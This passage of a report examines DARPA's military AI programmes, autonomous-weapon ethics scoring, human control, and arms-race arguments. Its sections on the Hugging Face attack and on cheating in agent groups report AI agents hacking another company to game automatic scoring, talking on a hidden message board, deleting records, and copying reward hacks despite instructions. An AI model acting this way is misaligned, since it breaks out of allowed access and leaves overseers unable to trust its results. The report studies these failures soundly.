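The proof would cover only the system's internal representation of the world, which may be wrong. If the neural network classifies the bus as a lorry, the system can follow the rule and still choose a target next to children. McCarthy's 1985 defence of missile software had the same gap. Built-in rules would still prevent some disasters, especially those in which the system has correctly identified the bus but another part of the software doesn't take it into account.

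Grosof supports the approach with a 2015 pilot project in which he and colleagues turned a banking regulation into rules a computer program could apply. He reports that the program was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it was compared with and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. Banking was a favourable case because the regulation was already in writing and the program did not have to identify objects in poor visibility.

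CLARA's teams also have to keep the amount of calculation manageable. Suppose a system has to consider 600 statements, each either true or false. A table giving the probability of every combination would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than a 1 followed by 180 zeros. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group can have its own table, for a total of only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, entries. This works only if the groups really are independent. On a battlefield, one dust storm could make many supposedly separate sensor readings wrong at once.

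DARPA requires every result to come with a proof that a computer can check, and the system must make no more errors than the best existing method. People must also be able to follow the explanation, so each step may break down into at most ten smaller ones. Awards are small, at no more than $2 million per team for two years, according to DARPA (2026). DARPA postponed the programme's planned start to 22 June 2026. The first phase lasts 15 months, so there should be no full results before autumn 2027.

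### Scoring the ethics of autonomous weapons

DARPA's most contested safety programme is ASIMOV, named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories explored how simple laws for robots could go wrong. It aims to measure how well autonomous weapons could follow military law and ethics. DARPA budgeted $5 million for it in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. The programme's teams do not build weapons or the software that controls them.

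DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) describes a benchmark meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a particular weapon handles it. An attack on a lone tank in an empty desert would be easy. It would be harder if civilians were nearby, the enemy pretended to surrender, the orders changed halfway through or the weapon lost contact with its commander. The results would be levels of readiness, similar to the scale NASA developed in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was ready for use.

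Testers would have to see more than the weapon's final decision. If a drone holds its fire near a hospital, for example, it may have recognised the hospital or lost track of the target. DARPA therefore wants "test ports" where testers can read the software's intermediate results, such as its estimate of civilian harm or whether it evaluated another target. Companies that sell closed systems would have to give testers at least partial access to them.

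The roboticist Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner, with two engineers from Lockheed Martin, show what such a score might look like in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In their example, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it has permission to attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team would simulate many versions of this scene and combine scores for the difficulty of the mission, the design of the weapon and its behaviour in each simulation.

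The weapon gets a number for each of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it just meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark conduct that exceeds what the law requires, such as accepting a cost to the mission to reduce harm to civilians. For example, the law may permit an attack on a child soldier who is shooting, but a weapon might earn extra credit if it could find an alternative to attacking.

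A 20 per cent improvement in legality is hard to define. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Anyone who writes a formula has to decide how much military advantage justifies a given number of deaths, and the score will reflect that decision. Arkin and colleagues labelled their diagram of claims and evidence "under development" and reported no scores for an actual weapon.

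DARPA's own targets mainly concern how well the benchmark measures. Coverage, the share of situations it can measure correctly, must reach 80 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability, the share of trials in which it returns the correct level despite small changes, must reach 68 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent in the second. If 30 of 50 similar scenes get the same score, repeatability is 60 per cent, which is below the first-year target. Teams must also reduce the number of inputs in the second year, but DARPA had not decided by how much.

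A benchmark could meet these targets with 95 per cent coverage and still fail on 50 of 1,000 situations, and those might be the unusual ones in which civilians are most at risk. DARPA also wants to judge a weapon's ethical reasoning separately from its ability to recognise objects. This helps engineers find the cause of a mistake, but a weapon with sound ethical reasoning could still kill a civilian it has mistaken for a soldier.

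Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by learning from poor decisions. Another philosopher, whose team had applied unsuccessfully, objected that DARPA was paying Raytheon, now RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including RTX's research centre, Lockheed Martin, smaller companies and the University of New South Wales. A government team checks the results and an outside group advises on ethics, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

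People who want autonomous weapons banned have the more basic objection that no machine should decide to kill a person, so a high score only makes the practice look respectable. DARPA's case for the programme gives them some support, because the agency compared ASIMOV with the technical standards that came before the wide use of wifi and Bluetooth, and argued that similar standards would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy.

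Defenders can reply that countries are developing these weapons anyway, and that without a test commanders would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show whether a computer can capture ethics. A clear failure would be good evidence against handing ethical decisions to machines. DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

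## Could these systems escape human control?

Warnings about losing control of military AI usually concern one of four problems. A machine may act too fast for anyone to judge what it is doing. A machine that can work without a radio link may carry on after its commanders want it to stop. Opposing machines may react to each other in ways neither side planned. Capable AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them.

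None of these problems requires a machine that is conscious or hates people. The evidence for them varies. Fast weapons under human supervision have killed friendly pilots, and in July 2026 AI agents under test at one company broke into another company's systems without being told to. The danger from lost radio links depends mostly on design choices. Large groups of opposing autonomous weapons have not yet fought each other, so the risk from such a battle is the hardest to judge.

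### Too little time to judge

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre when his computer showed five American missiles, one after another. He reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure. The satellite's software had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, recounts this in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020). He argues that people with less than about a minute to think tend to ignore contradictory evidence and suppress their doubts.

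Some of the machines DARPA has tested leave much less time than the minute Sharkey wants for thinking. Falcon, an unarmed experimental glider, flew at about 21,000 km/h, or 350 km a minute. At their closest in the 2023 dogfight, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 could have covered the distance between them in little more than a second. The safety pilots could switch the AI off, but they could not have considered each manoeuvre before it happened.

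People can make the decision to fire and still act on a computer's mistake, as happened with the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

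Because of cases like this, many critics demand meaningful human control, which requires more than having someone in or on the loop. In Sharkey's version, an expert who understands the situation decides whether an attack should begin. That person must have enough time to consider whether the target is legitimate, whether the attack is necessary and what it will probably do. The operator at Fort Knox would have met this standard only with a clear enough picture and time to study it. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sharkey objects that this could mean no human control if officials decided that none was appropriate.

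Defenders of fast weapons reply that people can make the important judgements in advance. Sharkey himself does not count the Phalanx gun on American warships or Israel's Iron Dome as fully autonomous. Both protect a limited area, shoot at incoming weapons instead of people, and work only after someone switches them on in an emergency. A captain who turns on the gun has already judged that anything flying at the ship that fast is probably a missile.

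That reply works well for a ship at sea, but less well for a drone that searches a town for an hour, because whoever launches it can't know who will be in the street 40 minutes later. Patriot is also defensive, yet its crew shot down a friendly aircraft. Advance judgement is therefore most reliable when the weapon works for a short time in a place with few civilians or friendly forces.

The armed forces also say they still check their AI agents' work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that all of its agents' work had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. He told DefenseScoop that no agent had permission to accept risks on its own. But he described the checks as something to reduce as the agents prove reliable. The Army has separately sought AI agents that could enter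 enemy networks, copy themselves to nearby devices and then delete themselves, with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*.

### Working without a signal

The best-known criticism of specific DARPA programmes is about drones that can act without their operators. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this criticism in *Robotics* (2015), a Nature commentary by four researchers on their concerns about intelligent machines. According to eeNews Europe's *AI expert say no to autonomous killer robots*, he cited two programmes as signs of how countries planned to use autonomous weapons.

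DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) program developed software for small quadcopters to fly fast and unaided through cities and inside buildings. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program was for teams of drones. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) describes CODE's aim as carrying out "all steps of a strike mission" when jamming has cut off the human commander. CODE's manager compared the drones to wolves that hunt in packs.

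Russell's criticism fits CODE better than FLA. DARPA presented FLA as research on navigation, and a drone that can fly through a damaged building could look for survivors as well as targets. CODE was meant for attack missions from the start, although DARPA said one person would supervise each team of drones. Neither programme proved that the United States would let drones choose whom to kill, but Russell was right about the direction of the research. DICE's agents are meant to run whole missions despite jamming, though only in simulation.

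Russell later came to worry more about a few people launching huge numbers of cheap weapons. Early campaigners had warned that autonomous weapons might hit civilians by accident, for example by mistaking a child's toy gun for a real one, a focus that Russell (2022) calls "a strategic mistake". He has argued elsewhere that a mass launch would be dangerous even if every weapon did exactly as ordered. Better human control over each weapon's software would not solve that problem.

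The limits designers build into a drone determine whether it can keep operating after its orders no longer apply. The most flexible limit is a recall, an order to stop or come home. It works only if the message gets past any jamming. The drone also has to check that the order is genuine, since an enemy could otherwise end the attack with a fake one. A stricter check makes fakes less likely to succeed, but it also makes the drone more likely to reject a real order that arrives damaged.

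A time limit needs only a clock on board. If a drone flies at 100 km/h and must shut down after an hour, it can reach any point in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. A 15-minute limit shrinks the circle to a sixteenth of that, about 2,000 square kilometres. But a time limit alone can't stop a drone early if circumstances change. If the two sides agree a ceasefire five minutes after launch, a drone with a 15-minute limit still has ten minutes left.

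A geographic limit keeps a drone inside a boundary on a map, but it is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its position. An enemy can send false GPS signals, and a drone that navigates without GPS has to estimate its position from cameras and motion sensors. If that estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone could be a kilometre off after 100 km, enough to put it over the wrong village. In its request for drone containers, DARPA asked for machines that could work for days without GPS, which would make both a short time limit and a precise boundary hard to apply.

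Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. Michael Klare, who writes about military policy, notes that autonomous weapons are supposed to return to base when this happens. He asks whether a swarm might override that rule and keep fighting, but offers no evidence that one would. Ordinary software faults are a better-documented danger. In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test in Maryland. A fault stopped it from following its programmed return, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. Automatic limits can also work, as they did in 2011 when DARPA's Falcon glider failed in flight and an onboard safety system brought it down in the Pacific without a human command.

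Having every drone return home when it loses its signal is a safe response, but it can let an enemy defeat a whole attack with a jammer. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue without contact. A compromise is to let a drone without a signal keep moving and observing, but not attack. This would prevent many mistakes, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of CODE, DARPA's program to help groups of drones find and attack targets despite jamming.

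Time limits are more complicated for groups of agents. If each truck in a simulated DICE mission had to stop after six hours, the other agents could treat a stopped truck as a breakdown and auction its job to a truck whose six hours had just begun. Each truck would stay within its own limit while the mission continued indefinitely. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the whole mission, and every agent that takes over part of the work, including any new agent, has to keep the original deadline.

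### When opposing systems meet

Armies keep their combat software secret, so nobody can test how one side's system will react to the other's. Sharkey illustrates the problem with two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other's prices in 2011. Both were selling the same out-of-print book about flies, which normally cost about $50, and one copy ended up priced at $23,698,655.93.

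Michael Eisen, a biologist who noticed the prices, worked out the rules. One seller charged 0.998 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because it did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, or more than tenfold in ten rounds. A $50 price would pass $23 million in about 55 rounds.

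The stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a more serious case. American share indexes fell by 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

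The fund's rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. High-speed trading programs buy some of these and quickly resell them to one another. Trading rises to 200,000 contracts, and the program now sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to own them. At the worst point of the actual crash, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their total holdings by only about 200. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

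Something similar could happen between two armed patrols. One side's software moves its patrol closer whenever it detects a radar, to identify the source. The other side's software switches on its radar whenever something approaches. Both rules are reasonable precautions, but together they could bring the patrols within firing range before either commander notices.

The comparison with the flash crash understates the danger of war in some ways. The exchange could pause everyone's trading at once, but no outside authority can do that to two armies. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Many of the trading programs, which were built to make money, stopped when conditions became too strange, whereas a weapon may be programmed to respond to danger with more force.

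In other ways, war should be less prone to this kind of runaway reaction. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but ships and drones need time to travel, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. Commanders can keep forces apart, and they can let software defend a ship against a missile without letting it attack the base that launched it. An accidental clash can usually become a war only if someone has already authorized the machines to advance or retaliate.

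Sharkey imagines a future, set in 2040, in which governments have given that permission. A faulty sensor makes a Russian robot tank shoot down an airliner, and within 22 minutes autonomous forces are fighting across eastern Europe. Jammed radios keep both sides' leaders from stopping them. The scenario shows how several failures could combine, but not that they are likely. It requires thousands of armed machines on a border, with permission to cross it and no effective limit on any of them.

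Some advocates of military AI share this concern. Klare quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 urged the armed forces to adopt AI quickly but also warned of "unintended conflict escalation" from untested interactions between autonomous weapons. He connects this warning with DARPA's Mosaic programme, which aimed to combine many cheap crewed and uncrewed systems in different ways. Ten types of machine can form 1,023 combinations, even ignoring the number of each. If the enemy also has ten types, there are more than a million possible pairings, far too many to test in the field.

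There is still little experience from which to estimate the risk. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reported in 2026 that true swarming remained largely unproven in combat. Most large drone displays follow fixed routes under central control. The lack of accidents between opposing swarms is therefore weak evidence of their safety.

### The Hugging Face attack

Until 2026, the argument that AI agents might pursue unwanted goals relied mostly on theory and small experiments. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the models were DARPA's. An internal research prototype led the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. The agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems inside a closed environment, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

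METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, investigated the incident. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack over six days. Some also tried to change or delete records of what they had done.

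The agents were trying to get credit for problems they had not properly solved. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they had already found a way to produce answers without doing the intended work. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. Some of the problems may have been impossible. The hardest 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board.

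Breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal, a step towards a better score. The score was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted to know, which was how well the agents could solve the problems. An article in War on the Rocks warns against describing the agents as malicious or rebellious, because a system that pursues a score can hide a shortcut simply to protect that score. Some agents even accepted that their own runs would end if this helped other agents, while some refused to join the attack.

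The incident also shows how supervision can fail when people have plenty of time to intervene but do not understand how serious the problem is. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the worst of the attack, and the staff on the loop traced it to agents using the message board. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the attack peaked.

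In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". It was the largest such case, but METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A failure rate cannot be calculated from that count because nobody has published how many times agents did similar work without trouble.

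### How cheating spreads in a group

A Google DeepMind study published in September 2026 shows how unwanted behaviour can spread when agents can see one another's work. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 unproved mathematical statements and told them not to cheat. The agents properly solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within half an hour the group had falsely "solved" the other 34, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

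Of the 100 agents, 9 cheated readily and 5 after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and some of them warned their peers, checked the false proofs or complained to the organisers. The remaining 62 never noticed. The complaints had no effect because nobody read them during the test. Honest agents also had a reason to give in, since only the first to submit an answer got credit and the cheats were using up the problems.

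According to The Indian Express, DeepMind's researchers concluded that agents should have open channels that people can monitor. If agents have no permitted way to communicate, they may create a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did. The researchers also favoured letting groups of agents govern themselves through agreed rules and gradual penalties. Their study only partly supports this. The open channels helped some agents discover the cheating but also helped it spread, and the agents that objected failed to stop it.

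*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, involving 20,111 agents, on what makes agents copy a cheat. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check the program contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they could not complete. The results below come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

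| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

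An agent that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly in a group. Catching cheats also did not always stop other agents from copying them. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission, and that the record also gives them a method that works. The second explanation would account for the agents that copied rejected cheats.

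Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated reached 30 per cent after three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but remained at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. These networks are about half the size of the groups DARPA plans for the first phase of DICE.

Some of Vaid's results are more reassuring. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which covered only one kind of task. They show that cheating can spread quickly under some conditions, but they don't measure how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

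### What carries over to military systems

Little of this applies to the machines DARPA has flown and driven so far. The X-62A's agents controlled an aircraft's movements but could not write messages, use other software or plan to deceive an examiner. They could still learn unwanted behaviour from a badly designed reward, as DeMay and colleagues warned, but it would appear as a strange manoeuvre. RACER's software also had a narrow task, which limits how far it can depart from its instructions.

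The 2026 evidence is much more relevant to DICE, whose agents would run on language models and similar systems. Suppose agents in a simulated mission must deliver fuel, and the software records a delivery when a truck reaches the gate. One agent sends its truck away without unloading and gets credit. Other agents see the accepted delivery and do the same, while the commander's screen shows that the base has plenty of fuel. No agent has been hacked, and the group's records show all of them as reliable.

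DARPA has planned for the possibility that some of DICE's agents will go rogue. A slide by Jha, the programme manager, lists "scheming to undermine control and containment measures" among the concerns about groups of AI agents, under a heading that calls such groups inevitable. DICE is eventually meant to tolerate a third of its agents going rogue, well above the 14 per cent that cheated in the DeepMind study. But this tolerance helps only if the other agents recognise the problem, and most of the agents in the DeepMind study did not.

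Companies are already connecting similar models to weapons. In a test in California, Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion parameters to plan an attack and direct smaller models on a vehicle and several drones. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that one drone then destroyed an unarmed truck without a person intervening during the attack. Scout AI had four Pentagon contracts at the time and said the system needed at least another year of work. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs such technology to compete, but that the models' reliability and security are hard to verify.

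### Bad instructions or loss of control?

Sceptics say that these incidents resulted from badly specified goals and careless permissions, which are familiar engineering problems. OpenAI had told its agents to pursue advanced attacks and ran the test without the safeguards it uses in public products. Some of the problems may have had no solution. DeepMind's agents competed for a score under a faulty grader. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence made a large difference. When agents working alone were told that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record cheated.

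On this view, engineers can reduce the danger by giving agents only the access they need, isolating tests from the internet, checking results in ways the agents can't see and rewarding them for reporting an impossible task. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, told CBS News he was confident people could keep control of AI. Matt Chessen of RAND, a research organisation, disagreed, saying the agents' abilities were already ahead of people's ability to supervise them.

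The sceptics are probably right that bad goals cause the bad behaviour, but knowing this does not make the problem easy, because engineers still cannot spot every bad goal in advance. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the agents got out. DeepMind and Vaid both told their agents not to cheat. OpenAI knew about reward hacking, which means earning a score in a way the designers did not intend, and had already fixed most of the cases it had found.

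This matters even more in war, where orders are often vague or impossible to carry out and the enemy is trying to create confusion. The limits on a military agent should therefore not depend on its cooperation. A physical switch that cuts power to a weapon after an hour gives better protection than an instruction to stop, provided the agent can't reset the switch. Restricting access is harder. A company can cut off an agent's internet connection during a test and still learn something useful, but an agent meant to attack can't do so without access to a network or a weapon.

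## Does defence research prevent an arms race or feed one?

The usual argument for funding weapons that may be hard to control is that a rival will build them anyway. DARPA's leaders add that early research protects the country from surprise, and that machines can take over jobs that get soldiers killed. Critics say the same research gives rivals a reason to hurry and makes wars easier to start. There is now evidence for parts of both arguments, though much of it comes from remotely piloted drones, which do not choose their own targets.

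### Surprise and deterrence

Walker (2018), then DARPA's director, told a House subcommittee in *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* that the United States could no longer dominate every kind of war and so had to be "highly lethal" in a few, in ways its strongest rivals did not expect. He wanted flexible, highly autonomous systems that would make an enemy's decisions harder, and he hoped they would deter a war as well as help win one. Winchell, the present director, repeated the aim of surprise in April 2026, according to *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni* (Koenig, 2026).

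Surprise and deterrence are hard to combine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that to deter an attack, a country has to show its enemy that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. A weapon the enemy doesn't know about can't deter it, but once the United States reveals the weapon, the enemy can start copying it or looking for a defence.

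Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, made a fuller case for autonomy as a deterrent. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he said that China and Russia had nearly matched America's networks of sensors and guided weapons. He argued that adding AI and autonomous systems would make the American networks more effective and so discourage either country from starting a conventional war.

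Work did not expect this lead to last. America's earlier lead in stealth and precision weapons had lasted 30 to 40 years, but he saw "a world of fast followers". The Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall had predicted in 1993 that rivals would catch up in guided weapons, and Work announced in December 2015 that they had, according to NDU Press (2016). This history partly supports the critics, because rivals ended up with similar weapons, although research had first given the United States decades of superiority.

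A research lead may also matter less than officials suggest. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put America's lead over China in AI at six to 12 months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that armed forces need years to put new AI to use. A country slightly behind in research could still be the first to use AI well in war.

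### Would rivals build them anyway?

Russia and China had their own plans for autonomous weapons. According to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, Russian planners set a goal in 2014 of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, and a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones together at an air show in 2016. Much of the technology also comes from ordinary companies. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) argued that a military ban might be impractical because equal or better systems could be on sale commercially. It also warned that armed forces without enough experts might end up with unsafe machines, which is an argument for having agencies like DARPA.

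Some critics of these weapons also expect them to spread. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the V-BAT, a drone that can fly in swarms and whose onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls on advanced chips started at 4,800 trillion operations a second, so they would not keep a similar computer out of another country's drones.

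A country that would build such weapons anyway may build more of them, and sooner, because of what a rival does. In September 2025 China displayed drones designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets. The Indian Express reported that Pentagon officials concluded their own programme was behind and pressed American companies to speed up. Anduril, a Californian weapons company, began making similar drones in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule.

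Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, openly gave the same motive in 2023 when she announced Replicator, a plan for thousands of autonomous machines. She promised to "counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own", referring to China's People's Liberation Army (quoted in Klare, 2024, *The Killer Robots Are Here. It’s Time to Be Worried*). The Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group is more than 200 times the group's 2026 budget of $225 million.

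This is good evidence that governments react to each other's weapons. It is weaker evidence against DARPA, because the Pentagon was reacting to machines on parade and to the size of China's forces, not to a research programme. But research plans can have an effect too. In 2017 the analyst Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers were closely studying American plans for AI, including Work's.

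### Would machines spare soldiers and civilians?

The claim that machines can save soldiers' lives is the easiest to support. When a RACER vehicle carries explosives up to a minefield, no soldier has to. INSS's *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice* quotes a speech in which Hicks said autonomous systems "put fewer people in the line of fire". But a vehicle that a soldier drives by remote control offers the same protection. Autonomy adds to that protection mainly when an enemy can jam the link or there are too few operators.

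Work used this argument against the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted him accusing its members of being willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths because of a weapon that might one day act without any human direction. He was more worried about software that tells people when to fire, especially when to fire nuclear missiles.

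Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, report that Work also expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people. In a remark that Gizmodo reprinted, he called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", which remains unproven.

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who later worked on ethics scores for weapons, developed the humanitarian argument in detail. DARPA had funded some of his earlier research on robots, as he notes in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014). *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* begins with the fact that a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal, but a robot could wait until it was clear whether the car was a threat.

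A robot also feels no anger, and engineers can design it not to ignore evidence that contradicts earlier assumptions. Arkin cites the belief that this human habit contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. He also suggests that soldiers might behave better if a robot in their unit could report crimes.

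Arkin's evidence is mostly about human troops. In a 2006 US military survey, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

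These figures show how badly people can behave in war, but not that machines would do better. The survey covers abuses such as kicking, which an armed drone couldn't commit, so it can't be used to estimate how many deaths drones would prevent. Robots running the same software could also all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers may judge the same scene differently. And robots would lack a conscience as well as anger, so they would carry out an order for a massacre unless engineers had made them refuse.

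Arkin acknowledges that several problems are unsolved, including how to tell fighters from civilians, how to turn the law into rules a machine can use, and how to assign responsibility. In *Counterpoint*, he recommends such weapons only for limited purposes, such as clearing rooms, guarding a demilitarised zone or fighting a high-intensity war between states. A reply to the "moral imperative" argument in Just Security also called for strict limits on where forces use autonomous weapons, and for people who can supervise them and switch them off. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which uses to allow.

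### Does replacing soldiers make war more likely?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main objection would apply even if Arkin were right. When machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, so starting a war is less politically risky for leaders. A government would face less opposition at home to attacking a weaker country, and small clashes between strong countries would become more common. Any of those clashes could escalate. All of this could happen without superhuman AI or illegal attacks, and even if a person approved every shot.

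Research on drones supports the first step. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies that found American presidents, officials and the public more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The studies concern remotely piloted drones, but the reason for this willingness, that no pilot can die, applies equally to autonomous ones.

The evidence on escalation, by contrast, suggests that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg tested this difference in wargames with national security professionals. Each group faced the same crisis, in which a rival shot down an American aircraft, but some groups lost a drone and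 others a crewed aircraft. No team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*.

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether this makes a major war more likely depends on the size of both effects, which nobody knows. Suppose two rivals have four clashes in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a war, which gives 0.4 expected wars. If drones double the clashes to eight but cut the chance to 4 per cent, the figure falls to 0.32. If they triple the clashes to twelve, with the same 4 per cent chance, it rises to 0.48.

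The wargames also tested only the loss of a drone. A government that ignores a lost drone might react very differently to a drone that kills its soldiers by mistake, and autonomous weapons could make such accidents more common.

### Pressure to restrict AI research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that autonomous weapons could harm open research on AI. If armies come to depend on machine learning, governments may restrict what AI researchers publish and where they travel, as they once did with nuclear physicists. They suggest that autonomous weapons could become central to war within five to ten years, so this warning is largely a forecast.

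The United States had already refused visas to some Chinese researchers and limited exports of advanced chips to China. The paper argues that such measures can backfire. During the early Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead the development of China's rockets.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) predicted that controls on software and algorithms would follow those on hardware. The evidence from DARPA's programmes is mixed. Most DICE research should be public, but part of SABER is classified.

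### A game with two countries

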